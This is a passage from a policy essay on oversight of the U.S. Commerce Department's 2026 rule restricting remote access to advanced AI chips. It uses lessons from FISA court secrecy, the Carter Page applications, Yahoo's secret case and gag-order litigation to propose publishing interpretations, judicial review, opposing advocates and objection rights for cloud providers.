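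Counting from March 17, the 180 days ended on September 13, 2026. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported that the date had passed without a release. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide misconduct. The statute supports the critics less than they suggest. In the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, the 180 days run from "the commencement of such review", and the section sets no date by which a review must begin, so an administration could say that it started late.

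That defense would be awkward here because the government promises in its own documentation to complete a review "within 180 days of issuance", according to a WIRED report reposted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, also told senators in July that he expected a release before the statutory deadline. The chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, had asked for publication by May 15. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued for the opinion on November 24 after the director's office failed to respond to its request.

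Asking the FISA court directly to release its rulings does not work. Another Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse entry records that in 2016 the ACLU asked the court to unseal its significant rulings since September 11, 2001. According to the ACLU, the government's position was that the 2015 duty did not cover opinions written before the act. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (2021) recounts that the FISA court dismissed the request because an earlier appeal ruling had held that it lacked jurisdiction over such claims.

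In a compute scheme, the deadline for publishing an interpretation should run from the day an official adopts it, because nobody can postpone that date. The agency should also face a consequence for missing the deadline. The 2015 duty does not stop collection when the government publishes late.

### Words in the November rule that officials could stretch

The rule applies when a data center provides compute "to or for" a company from a restricted country. "To" is clear enough, but "for" is less so. Suppose a software firm in Singapore with no Chinese owner rents 1,000 chips, trains a model on them and licenses the model to a company in Shenzhen. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule as covering that firm, as does Katten. But a firm whose chatbot has a few Chinese businesses among its subscribers worldwide also provides a model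 to those businesses. An official could read "for" broadly to include this firm, or leave it out to protect a favored exporter.

The meaning of "linked" determines which sites' chips count together toward the threshold. The definition mentions copying data between sites, which large cloud companies do routinely, and the preamble says that digital links count. If ordinary backup is enough to link two sites, a company's worldwide network could count as one data center, and a customer with small amounts of capacity in several countries could need a license. If sites are linked only when one job can run across them, the same customer might not need one.

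"Knowledge" may be the most open to interpretation of the three words. It depends on whether the data center has supplied "sufficient information" about its customers, and officials decide what is sufficient. National Law Review also notes that suppliers must ask whether persons in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. This question is broader than the headquarters test for a license. A French company with a minority shareholder in Beijing would need no license, but a supplier might have to obtain a record of the shareholder.

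These words could support an argument like the Section 215 one. An official might reason that a restricted company could be hiding behind any customer, that a supplier can find it only by examining all of them, and that "sufficient information" therefore means the complete customer list with ownership records. BIS officials could then demand those lists from suppliers under their ordinary record-keeping powers. There is no public evidence that BIS reads the rule this way. If it adopted this reading in private guidance to suppliers, most customers on the lists would have no way to know.

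### How BIS changed its mind about rented compute

In 2009 a company asked BIS whether renting out computing capacity was an export. BIS answered that it was not, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It published the answer without the company's name, and cloud providers relied on it for years.

In October 2023 BIS barred the export of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS did not specify that a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed its separate rule for cloud providers. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, the corrections BIS made to its chip rules that year did not discuss whether further controls might apply to cloud customers training large models.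 BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access to chips. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and Congress has not passed one.

In November 2026 BIS said that the 2023 rule had always covered some rentals. Under this reading, an exporter already needed a license if a restricted company was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. WilmerHale reports that BIS tells companies that broke the rule to disclose the violation voluntarily. National Law Review calls the position retroactive and expects it to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia.

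If BIS held this reading in 2023 and did not publish it, it was secret law for three years. If BIS adopted the reading in 2026, it is applying a new interpretation to contracts that companies signed under the old guidance. Defenders can answer that the words "for an entity" were always public and that a company leasing most of a data center to a Chinese customer should have asked. They could add that the 2009 opinion concerned the service of renting capacity, whereas the 2023 rule concerned the shipment of chips. That distinction has some force, but a lawyer who read the 2009 opinion and the 2023 text and knew that the department supported new legislation would reasonably have told a client that renting was lawful.

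BIS did at least announce the change, so companies can dispute it in public comments. A company accused over a past lease could also argue that it had no fair warning. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2012, when it refused to defer to a new Labor Department interpretation that could have made drug companies liable for years of a pay practice the department had never challenged. Nobody could have made such an argument about the meaning of "relevant" before 2013.

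### Letters that bind one company

BIS can send a notice to a single supplier. Export lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters, because the regulations require a license when BIS "informs" someone of a risk. Under the November rule, according to National Law Review, BIS can send one because of an "unacceptable risk", or it can amend the regulations for everyone instead.

The power is useful because officials can stop the next shipment the same afternoon they learn that a data center is a front for a Chinese military supplier. A public amendment would take longer and would alert the front company. A clear instruction also helps the company making the shipment, which no longer has to guess whether it has "knowledge".

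But BIS has used letters for much broader restrictions. After the 2022 letter about Nvidia's A100 and H100, BIS told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a license to export its H20 chip to China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the published limits. The public learned of this when Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In May 2025 BIS sent letters restricting sales of chip-design software to China. It withdrew these industry-wide restrictions in early July without ever having issued a regulation.

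Publicly traded companies, such as Nvidia, must disclose important business risks. A privately owned data center operator in Johor would have no such duty. If BIS judged one of its arrangements too risky, a nearby competitor would not know and might set up the same arrangement in good faith. BIS could also treat two similar suppliers differently, and neither could prove it.

A letter that stops one shipment because of facts about one buyer is like a warrant, and keeping it confidential hides little about what the law means. But if the letter states that two data centers are "linked" because they use the same scheduling software, BIS has interpreted the rule. That sentence should be public even if the names stay secret. The officials who write the letters have a reason to call them routine, so Commerce could have someone outside their office read the letters every quarter and identify the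 interpretations.

### Comparing the remedies

Publishing every interpretation in full, with names removed, would help companies most, because they could read the reasoning and apply it to their own case. The usual objection is that legal reasoning can't be separated from secret facts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Surveillance Court Orders Prove Hard to Declassify*, officials tried in 2010 to declassify significant FISA court rulings, and one later said that no intelligible text of any consequence remained after the redactions. Eagan's opinion is evidence against that claim, because the court published it less than four weeks after ordering a review. The evidence is imperfect, since the leak had already exposed the program that redactions would otherwise have protected.

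Separating the rule from the facts is easier if authors plan for it. An official interviewed by the Federation thought a "tearline" opinion, which sets the general findings apart from the classified details, might work, though he found it awkward for agencies to tell a court how to write. BIS writes its own interpretations, so it would not have that problem. It could state the rule on one page and the facts on another, then publish only the first page, as it published the 2009 opinion.

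Summaries would be quicker to release, but what they say depends on who writes them. In 2012 Senator Jeff Merkley proposed an amendment requiring a summary when the government could not declassify a FISA court order, but the Senate rejected it. The official interviewed by the Federation objected that a Justice Department summary would give only the administration's understanding of the ruling. Under the 2015 law, the attorney general must state that the summary is not part of the court's opinion, which warns readers but does not make the summary more accurate. The March 2026 fact sheets are a reason for caution, because the agency had just lost a ruling and published favorable figures without mentioning it. Summaries are best kept for the rare interpretation that officials cannot disguise otherwise, and someone outside the office that wants the interpretation should check them against the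 original.

The strongest remedy is a rule that an unpublished interpretation does not bind anyone. BIS could not rely on its own reading until it published it, so no watchdog would have to notice a missed deadline. The Administrative Procedure Act already contains a version of this rule. It bars an agency from using a general interpretation against someone if the agency should have published it and did not, unless that person had actual notice of it. Congress's exemption for export controls does not cover that section, so a supplier facing a fine could in principle invoke it. But a company that needs BIS to approve its future licenses may prefer to comply with the unpublished reading.

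This rule also fails to cover interpretations that loosen a duty. The agencies' reading of "query" spared them paperwork and oversight, and they did not use it against anyone. Similarly, BIS could privately decide that a favored operator's sites were not "linked", and no company would have a penalty to contest. The rule for compute should therefore also bar the agency from relying on an unpublished reading to grant an exception or leave something out of its public totals. A grace period of perhaps 30 days would let BIS act at once in an emergency and write its explanation afterwards.

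### Whether publication teaches evasion

The November rule already publishes the number an evader needs most. Publishing what "linked" means would also help the evader, because it would show exactly how separate two providers must be to avoid being counted together. If BIS said that a shared scheduling system links two data centers and a shared building owner does not, an evader would rent from two data centers that share a building owner but not a scheduling system.

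That drawback is real, but it is a reason to fix the rule. A customer that arranges its business to fall outside a published definition shows BIS where the definition is too narrow, and BIS can amend it without the usual notice period. Secrecy is also less effective against determined evaders than it seems. A Chinese company with good lawyers can test the limits by sending one application through a subsidiary and seeing whether the supplier refuses. A university renting chips for medical research is more likely to guess, and if it guesses cautiously, it gives up computing capacity that the rule was not meant to restrict.

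The objection is much stronger for facts about detection. BIS should not publish which payment patterns lead it to suspect a front company, which data centers it is watching or what an intelligence agency told it about a customer. Those facts help a company avoid getting caught, whereas an interpretation tells it what the law forbids. The two can be hard to separate when a definition depends on a secret technique, such as a way to recognize a training run from its power use. BIS could then publish the legal test and withhold the method of measurement. If publishing an interpretation would expose an ongoing investigation, BIS could delay publication until a stated date, provided that the interpretation cannot be used to penalize anyone outside the investigation before then.

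## Have an independent judge and an opposing side hear government requests

Companies can dispute a legal interpretation once BIS has published it, but publication doesn't help a customer whom officials have confused with another company, because the facts in that customer's file stay secret. Someone outside the agency has to test those facts before the government acts on them. American surveillance law gives that job to the FISA court, where a judge normally hears only from the government.

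### How an application moves through the FISA court

To wiretap a suspected spy in the United States, the government has to show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that such a person uses the phone or account it wants to monitor. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the procedure in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The lapse of Section 702 in June 2026 did not affect these individual applications (Homeland Security News Wire, *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday*, 2026).

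One of the eleven judges is on duty in Washington each week. At least seven days before it wants an order, the Justice Department sends the court a near-final draft of its application, known as a "read copy". One of the court's own lawyers checks the draft against the statute, often telephones the department with questions, and writes the judge an analysis that points out any weaknesses. The judge may be ready to approve the draft as it stands, or may want more facts, a shorter period of surveillance or regular reports on it. The staff lawyer tells the department, which can then amend the application, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it. Nobody at the hearing speaks for the target. The court keeps the staff lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes so that whoever considers a renewal can see the earlier doubts.

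In an emergency, the attorney general can start surveillance at once and apply to the court within seven days. For the yearly Section 702 certification, the Justice Department usually sends the court a draft about a month before the final filing. Several of the court's staff lawyers read the draft, and the court has 30 days from the final filing to rule. If the judge finds a defect, the government must correct it within 30 days or stop the surveillance.

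The staff lawyers are the closest thing to a skeptic in this procedure, but they work for the court and check whether an application meets the law as the court understands it. Walton wrote that they spent more time on the bulk phone-records applications than on ordinary ones, yet no judge explained in writing why all those records were "relevant" until after the program leaked.

### What the approval figures measure

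Critics call the court a rubber stamp because it almost never refuses the government. According to the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki, the court granted 18,742 warrants from 1979 to 2004 and rejected four applications, all in 2003. It later granted parts of those four.

Walton answered that such figures cover only final applications. The department often rewrites or withdraws a draft after learning that the judge won't sign it, and the yearly totals that the attorney general sends to Congress leave those cases out. Walton's court had begun keeping its own count, which showed that its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of the matters submitted from July through September 2013, either to the information the government had provided or to the powers it received. He also pointed out that judges in ordinary criminal cases refuse wiretap applications even less often,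 turning down five of 13,593 from 2008 through 2012.

The comparison with criminal wiretaps supports the court less than it seems to. Prosecutors who want to use wiretap evidence at trial must first give the defendant the application, so an agent who writes one knows that a defense lawyer may challenge every line. The target of intelligence surveillance usually never learns of it, and in the few cases that reach trial, judges have almost always kept the application from the defense.

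In the latest yearly statistics, the share of applications the court changed or refused depends heavily on the method of counting. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance and modified the orders in eight, or about 3 percent. The courts' own count uses draft applications and includes physical searches. Of 257 drafts, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright, so it changed or refused 39 percent.

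A year earlier, the court decided 307 applications of the same types, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. It modified or partly denied 79 of them, about 26 percent, and denied none outright. The judges may have grown stricter in 2025, or the government may have sent them weaker or more unusual applications. We can't tell which from the totals.

The Administrative Office counts an order as modified if the judge adds a reporting requirement, shortens the surveillance, corrects the description of a target or phone, or changes the rules for handling Americans' information. It does not count cases where the judge's questions led the government to add facts supporting probable cause. The yearly figures therefore leave out the kind of intervention that would best show whether judges test the evidence. Walton's 24.4 percent included changes to the government's information,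 so it isn't directly comparable with the later figures.

Walton warned that deciding whether a change was substantial, or whether the court alone had caused it, could be "a judgment call". The three months he reported on began only weeks after the Snowden disclosures, when the court was under unusual public scrutiny, though he thought the period typical. The law professor Vladeck (2013), in *Two FISA Data Questions for Joel Brenner*, treated the letter as significant data on the court's dealings with the government. But in comments published by CIO, a technology magazine, he called the number "practically useless without a deeper sense of the nature of the push back".

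A high approval rate doesn't show whether a court is careful, because even a careful court would approve nearly everything if the Justice Department sent it only strong applications. Frequent changes by the court are better evidence of care, since they show that somebody reads the drafts. But a judge can shorten an order and add a reporting requirement without learning that the application's main claim is false. To find out how often that happens, someone has to compare applications with the FBI's files.

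### What four judges did not know about Carter Page

The FBI suspected that Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, was working with the Russian government. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the Justice Department applied to the FISA court four times for authority to monitor him. A different judge approved each application, giving the FBI about eleven months of surveillance. The department's Office of the Inspector General, an internal watchdog, later examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. Its *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) identified seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application alone. It found at least 17 across all four, according to the ABA Journal.

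The first application relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. The FBI told the judge that Steele's earlier information had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings", which overstated his record. It left out that Steele himself had described one of his main sources as a "boaster" who might embellish. It also said it believed Steele had not given his findings directly to a news site, because he had told agents that he shared his research only with the FBI and his client. But the FBI's own supporting file showed that Steele had told agents he had also gone to the State Department.

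The most damaging omission was Page's relationship with another government agency. That agency had told the FBI that Page was its approved "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013 and had told it about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. At least one of those dealings overlapped with the evidence against him in the application. A judge would probably have viewed Page's Russian contacts differently on learning that he had described some of them to the American government.

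The application had received more scrutiny than usual before it reached the court. Several senior Justice Department officials read it, and one of them, Stuart Evans, kept asking whether Steele's work had a political purpose. Because he persisted, the FBI added a footnote speculating that the person who hired Steele wanted to discredit Trump's campaign. But the investigators had not given the department's lawyers the contrary facts, so neither Evans nor the judge could ask about them. The FBI's accuracy check did not help much either, because for information from a confidential source, agents had to document only that the application repeated what the source had told them, not that the source was right.

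The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the FBI's decision to seek the orders. But the errors made the evidence look stronger than it was, according to a passage of the review quoted by The Daily Wire. The Justice Department later told the court that it had lacked probable cause for at least the last two orders.

One politically charged case could not show how common such errors were, so the inspector general sampled 29 other applications. Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020) reported errors in all 29. In fact, the FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and auditors found problems in each of the other 25. Many were minor, such as a wrong date or a missing document, and the Justice Department later judged only a handful material. The sample therefore gives little support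 to the idea that the FBI regularly misled judges about who was a spy, but it does show that the FBI's accuracy check had been failing in ordinary cases without the court noticing.

An opposing lawyer who saw only what the judge saw would probably not have caught many of the errors in the Page application. A good advocate might have asked which criminal proceedings had used Steele's information, but would have had no reason to ask about Page's relationship with another agency. The FBI already had all the missing information when it filed the first application, so an opponent with the right to read the investigators' files could have found it. Investigators who expected an opponent to read their files might also have put more of it in the application.

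### The amicus reform and the judges' objections

Until 2015 a FISA judge had no regular way to get an opposing view. Walton wrote that the act gave the court no mechanism for inviting one, although the higher review court had accepted briefs from a civil-liberties group and a defense-lawyer group in 2002. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 created a list of candidates to serve as amicus. The court must appoint one of them when it thinks a request raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate, and may appoint one in any other case. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* lists some of the questions amici have addressed, such as whether the government could keep bulk phone records after the program that collected them ended.

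Judge John Bates, who ran the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts and had earlier presided over the FISA court, argued against a broader role for an outside advocate in a January 2014 report to congressional committees and a further letter that May, according to *National Security Cases*. He argued that a permanent advocate would be unnecessary in most cases, because they concerned particular suspects and depended on the facts. He also said the advocate could not talk to the target or investigate independently, so the hearing would not be truly adversarial. In his view, involving an advocate in every case would slow the court down, and agencies might tell judges less if an outside lawyer would also hear it. He wanted judges to decide when they needed help.

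Congress largely let the judges decide when to appoint an amicus, and they have done so sparingly. The courts made seven amicus appointments of five people in 2024, against 352 applications. They never found that year that an appointment would be inappropriate, which means the judges saw few requests as raising new questions of law.

That test would not have required an amicus in the Page case, because the law on agents of a foreign power was old and the problems were with the facts. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to bring amici into more of the sensitive cases, including those involving political campaigns, but the bill never became law.

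The Page case also weakens Bates's warning about candor. The judges received an incomplete account even though no outsider took part, so excluding opponents does not guarantee full disclosure. Bates's point about investigation is stronger, because an advocate who can't look into the facts adds little to a factual dispute. Congress could deal with that by giving the advocate access to the files.

In 2024 Congress required the court to appoint an amicus for each Section 702 certification, unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. The court appointed amici for the March 2025 certification, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. But Congress confined amici to the issues that the court identifies, so an amicus has no right to raise a problem the judge missed.

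In a January 2025 case, the FBI applied to use a classified surveillance technique that raised new legal issues. According to an opinion released by the ODNI, the court appointed an amicus and then refused the application for lack of probable cause. The case suggests that an amicus can help a court decide a new legal question, but one refusal is weak evidence, since the judge might have reached the same result alone.

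### Which compute requests need a judge

BIS can already demand an exporter's records without asking a judge, and the FBI's use of similar powers is a reason for caution. With a national security letter, the FBI can obtain certain customer records from phone companies, banks and others without a judge's approval. The Justice Department's report for 2025 lists about 29,200 such requests, more than 100 for every proposed application to wiretap or search. Congress accepts this partly because customer records reveal less than the content of calls. But agencies prefer powers that need no approval, so if judges had to approve compute demands under one provision and not another, officials would use the other. An approval requirement should therefore cover any compulsory demand for customer information, whatever legal power BIS cites.

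The volume also makes it impractical to have a judge approve everything. A routine report, such as the monthly one on chips in the five named countries, needs no judge because its contents are set in advance by the reporting instructions. The instructions themselves may need a judge's review, because BIS could change them to require every data center's full customer list. That would be a bulk demand, even if the form still looked routine.

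In a follow-up demand, BIS asks for a named customer's file, perhaps because a payment came from an unexpected bank. These demands need a quick, independent check that BIS has a reason and has identified the right company. Bulk demands justify a slower hearing with an opposing lawyer because they cover customers whom nobody suspects individually, so an error or an overbroad theory affects far more people.

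#### Administrative judges

Administrative judges work inside the executive branch but decide cases under rules meant to protect them from pressure. They would be well suited to reviewing follow-up demands. BIS could submit two pages and the supporting documents, and a judge could decide within two or three working days, usually without a hearing. The Supreme Court suggested in 2015 that an administrative judge could review a police demand for a hotel's guest register, which is also a business's record of its customers.

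Administrative judges have limited independence. One already hears the evidence in BIS penalty cases, but the Under Secretary who runs BIS makes the final decision. In February 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer defend some of the legal protections that keep agency heads from firing such judges. A compute scheme should use judges from outside the Commerce Department and let only a federal court overturn their decisions.

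#### Ordinary courts

Federal tax law offers a model for bulk demands. If the Internal Revenue Service wants a company's records on customers whose names it doesn't know, it must first get a federal judge's approval. It has to define the group, give a reasonable basis for believing that its members may have broken tax law, and show that it can't readily get the information elsewhere.

In November 2016 the tax agency used this procedure to seek records on American customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The court heard only the government and approved the demand in full in about two weeks. The demand shrank only after Coinbase refused to comply. The agency cut it from roughly half a million customers to about 14,000, and in November 2017 the court enforced an even narrower version.

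The Coinbase dispute took a year, which would be too long if BIS were trying to identify a military customer. Much of the delay arose because Coinbase could argue only after the court had approved the demand. If an opposing lawyer took part from the start, a judge could probably decide in three to six weeks. Under a similar test, BIS would have to explain why it needed, for example, the files of all customers using more than half the licensing threshold in one Malaysian state. It could not demand every customer's records just because a front company might be among them. Ordinary judges have little experience with chip clusters, but they regularly decide patent and trade secret disputes with the help of experts, and they can seal customers' names while leaving the legal argument public.

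#### A specialist court

The FISA court has cleared staff, secure rooms and a seven-day routine for reviewing applications. If Congress extended the court's authority to compute, it could handle a well-prepared follow-up demand in a week and a bulk program in one or two months. But the court works in secret by default, and most compute records are ordinary commercial information, so sending it every request would create unnecessary secrecy. Bates also warned in 2014 that adding a large volume of records requests would transform a small part-time court.

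The FISA court is better suited to the occasional demand that depends on classified intelligence, such as an intercepted message naming a front company. An ordinary court could hear the rest of the case. Congress would have to make BIS explain why it needed the FISA court, or officials might attach a classified paragraph to every demand to get it heard there.

#### British-style judicial commissioners

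Britain uses judicial commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, rather than a court like the FISA court to review surveillance warrants. Under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister signs an intelligence warrant and a commissioner must approve it before the agency can use it. In urgent cases the agency can start immediately, and the commissioner then has three working days to decide. Bulk warrants also need a commissioner's approval. Requests for phone and internet records, roughly 200,000 a year, mostly go to trained officials who work under the chief commissioner.

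Parliament told the commissioners to apply the principles that courts use when reviewing government decisions. Critics feared that this would let them approve any warrant that was not plainly irrational. The commissioners answered in published guidance in 2018 that they would apply a stricter test. But a commissioner ordinarily reads only the government's case. The British system adds independence and speed but no opposing side, so it would be as vulnerable as the FISA court to an application like the one against Page.

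Compute oversight could borrow this division of labor. Trained reviewers who do not answer to BIS could approve follow-up demands within days, and a commissioner could decide bulk demands within two or three weeks. But Congress would have to create the office, whereas ordinary courts already exist, so courts are the better first choice for bulk demands unless BIS makes more than they can handle.

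### Giving the opposing lawyer something to work with

Suppose BIS tells a judge that a firm in Singapore is probably a front because it shares an address with the subsidiary of a restricted Chinese company. The judge has no obvious reason to doubt this. A lawyer with access to BIS's file may find that the address belongs to an agent who registers thousands of companies, and that a BIS analyst pointed this out in an email. The lawyer could then challenge BIS's claim without speaking to the customer, which answers part of Bates's objection.

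An opposing lawyer in compute cases would therefore need a security clearance, the right to read the agency's whole file on the request, and freedom to raise any issue, including legal ones. For example, WilmerHale considers the November rule an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, and government lawyers have little reason to raise that with a judge.

Opposing every follow-up demand would be expensive, and Bates was right that many cases are routine. But a judge can't identify the faulty applications by reading them, because they leave out the facts that would reveal the faults. The lawyer could contest every bulk demand and a random share of the follow-up demands, perhaps one in ten. Officials would not know in advance which files the lawyer would open. If the office found many errors, Congress could raise the share.

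Waiting a few days for a hearing would rarely matter, because exporters must keep their records for years and training a large model at the licensing threshold takes months. If BIS learned that a customer was about to finish a dangerous model or move its work elsewhere, it could take the records at once and apply for the judge's approval within three working days, as British agencies do. If the judge refused, BIS would have to delete the records and could not use them against the customer.

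## Let cloud providers and their customers object

An opposing lawyer who reads the government's file may still know little about the company that has to hand over the records or the customers in them. The company knows about both. It is often the only party outside the government that has heard of the demand, so if it complies quietly, nobody else can object.

### Yahoo's secret case

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of Section 702. That November the government sent Yahoo directives requiring it to help monitor some of its users abroad. Yahoo refused, and the government asked the FISA court to make it comply.

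Yahoo argued that the surveillance was overbroad and violated the Fourth Amendment because it was done without warrants based on probable cause, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yahoo says US government threatened $250,000-a-day fines to get user data*. The government replied that Yahoo lacked standing, the legal right to bring the argument, because the privacy at stake belonged to its users. The users did not know about the directives, so nobody could have raised the objection if the judges had agreed with the government. The judges let Yahoo argue because Congress had given companies the right to challenge a directive.

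The judges saw supporting papers from the government that Yahoo's lawyers never saw, according to Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*, which draws on an account by two of those lawyers. In April 2008 the FISA court ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo appealed and asked to hold off complying until the appeal was decided, but the court refused. The government proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and another $420 million after the next four. The Next Web's *Yahoo reveals it faced $250,000 per day fines from the US* (2014) attributes the threat to the court, but Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, attributed it to the government. Yahoo began handing over data before the appeal judges ruled.

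The judges ruled against Yahoo in August 2008, holding that the government did not need a warrant for this kind of foreign intelligence surveillance and that its safeguards were reasonable. They also wrote that Yahoo had presented "no evidence of any actual harm". Yahoo had little chance of getting such evidence, because the government's rules for choosing targets and handling their messages were secret.

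With the court's permission, the government then showed papers from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to cooperate, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Those companies learned that a large competitor had fought and lost, but the opinion that the appeal court released to the public in January 2009 was redacted and did not name Yahoo. The government had told Yahoo's lawyers that they might have to wait 25 years to discuss the case. After the Snowden disclosures, Yahoo asked the court to unseal the file, and about 1,500 pages came out in September 2014. Bell said that parts were still classified and "unknown even to our team", according to Common Dreams' *How US Govt Bullied Yahoo! over NSA Access to User Data* (2014).

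### Why the phone companies did not object

Section 215 also let companies challenge an order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 14-01 Opinion and Order* (2014) repeats Judge Eagan's August 2013 remark that no company ordered to produce phone records in bulk had ever done so. The opinion answered what was apparently the first challenge. In December 2013 Richard Leon, a federal trial judge in Washington, had found the phone-records program probably unconstitutional. A phone company, which the Washington Post identified as Verizon, then asked the surveillance court to vacate, modify or reaffirm its order. The court reaffirmed it in March 2014.

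The companies had little reason to object sooner. Congress had protected them from lawsuits if they produced records in good faith, and customers could not leave in protest because they did not know about the orders. According to a 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which the Guardian later published, the court orders themselves originated in a phone company's worries. The companies had been supplying call records since 2001 on the president's authority alone. After press reports about warrantless surveillance in December 2005, one of them became uneasy about continuing unless the government compelled it. The 2006 order gave the company the protection from liability it wanted, and its customers' records continued to go to the NSA.

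Eagan's remark is therefore weak evidence that the orders were lawful. The Second Circuit held in 2015 that they were unlawful, in a case brought by a customer that learned of the program from a leak.

Companies still had some leverage in 2026. Grayer, Perez and Lyngaas (2026) reported in *US intel officials scramble to keep surveillance law running amid Iran war* that some carriers had privately warned the administration they would stop collecting when Section 702 expired, because they feared liability. Laperruque (2026) answered in *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms* that existing directives legally stay in force until they expire, even if Section 702 lapses first. Events since the June lapse have mostly supported him. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially, according to a report by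 The Intercept relayed in Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted Congress to renew the law soon so that internet companies would not refuse to comply. His testimony about collection is credible because it weakened his case for urgency.

Companies gain leverage from doubt about whether the law protects them, and they have the most when a legal authority is about to expire. The carriers in Grayer and colleagues' account wanted legal assurances for themselves, not better protection for the people whose messages they carried. Clayton could even cite the risk that they would refuse as a reason to renew the program. Cloud providers may gain similar leverage from the dispute over BIS's power to issue the November rule, and they too could trade it for immunity. Any immunity Congress grants should cover only the reporting the law requires, so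 that a provider that volunteers more does so at its own risk.

### Gag orders and counts that start at zero

A gag order forbids a company to reveal that it has received a demand. The 2013 Verizon order let the company tell only its lawyers, the people it needed to carry out the order and anyone else the FBI approved. The usual reason for a gag is that a suspect who learned of the demand would destroy evidence or switch to another service. That reason is strongest at the start of an investigation, but gags often outlast the need for them.

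The FBI can attach a gag to a national security letter without asking a judge. In 2004 Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York called Calyx, received such a letter and sued as "John Doe" with the ACLU's help. The FBI dropped its demand for the records in 2006 but kept the gag. Merrill could not identify himself as the plaintiff until 2010, and could not say what kinds of records the FBI had wanted until a judge lifted the rest of the gag in 2015. Congress made objecting easier that year. A company that wants to speak can now notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a judge to keep the gag in place.

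Cloud companies also receive gag orders in ordinary criminal cases. When Microsoft sued over these orders in April 2016, it counted 2,576 in 18 months, of which 1,752 had no end date. In October 2017 the Justice Department told prosecutors to seek orders of a year or less in most cases, and Microsoft dropped the suit.

After the Snowden disclosures, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the FISA court to let them publish how many national security demands they received. They settled with the Justice Department in January 2014. A company could report national security letters and FISA orders separately in bands of 1,000, or combine everything in bands of 250. Both sets of bands started at zero, so a company with no demands and one with 200 could publish the same range. A company also had to wait two years before counting the first order it received for a new service. Congress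 wrote a version of these terms into law in 2015, with bands as narrow as 100.

Twitter wanted to publish exact numbers, including zeros, and sued in October 2014. It lost in the trial court in 2020 and on appeal in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. The judges relied partly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not read. They accepted that exact numbers would help adversaries work out which services the government was watching. That danger is real for a small service, where a suspect would learn a great deal from a change from zero to one. But Twitter spent more than nine years on the case without winning the right to publish exact numbers, so Congress would do better to set publication rules for compute before anyone has to sue.

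### Why a cloud provider would rather report

The November rule apparently leaves a supplier or data center free to tell a customer what it has handed over, but commercial interests may keep the company quiet.

The rule has no exception for foreign data centers that American companies operate, according to WilmerHale, so it also covers the overseas sites of the largest cloud companies. Those companies also sell to the government. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Joseph Nacchio, the former head of the phone company Qwest, claimed that the NSA denied it contracts after he refused a surveillance request in early 2001. He had been convicted of insider trading and needed a defense, and nobody has proved the claim. Even without proof of retaliation, a provider may hesitate to sue a large customer, and it may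 also need BIS to approve its next license.

Fear of penalties pushes a company the same way. Civil fines under the export law can reach twice the value of a transaction, and deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which it mentioned in a May 2025 warning about Chinese chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Suppose a supplier expects to earn $2 million on a sale and thinks it would owe $50 million if the end customer turned out to be restricted. The sale loses money on average if the chance of that exceeds 4 percent, so the supplier would refuse a customer that is 95 percent likely to be innocent. The supplier faces no penalty for refusing or reporting an innocent customer.

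The presumption against data centers that withhold customer information makes it even harder to object. WilmerHale notes that it also covers a data center that is "unable to provide" the information. A European data center might be unable to share it because privacy law restricts what it can send abroad about individual shareholders, and another might refuse because it thinks the supplier is asking for too much. Either way, the supplier has a strong reason to cancel the sale. Yahoo got a hearing before it had to choose between compliance and a fine, but a data center that withholds a customer list could lose its chips without any official deciding that the supplier was entitled to the list.

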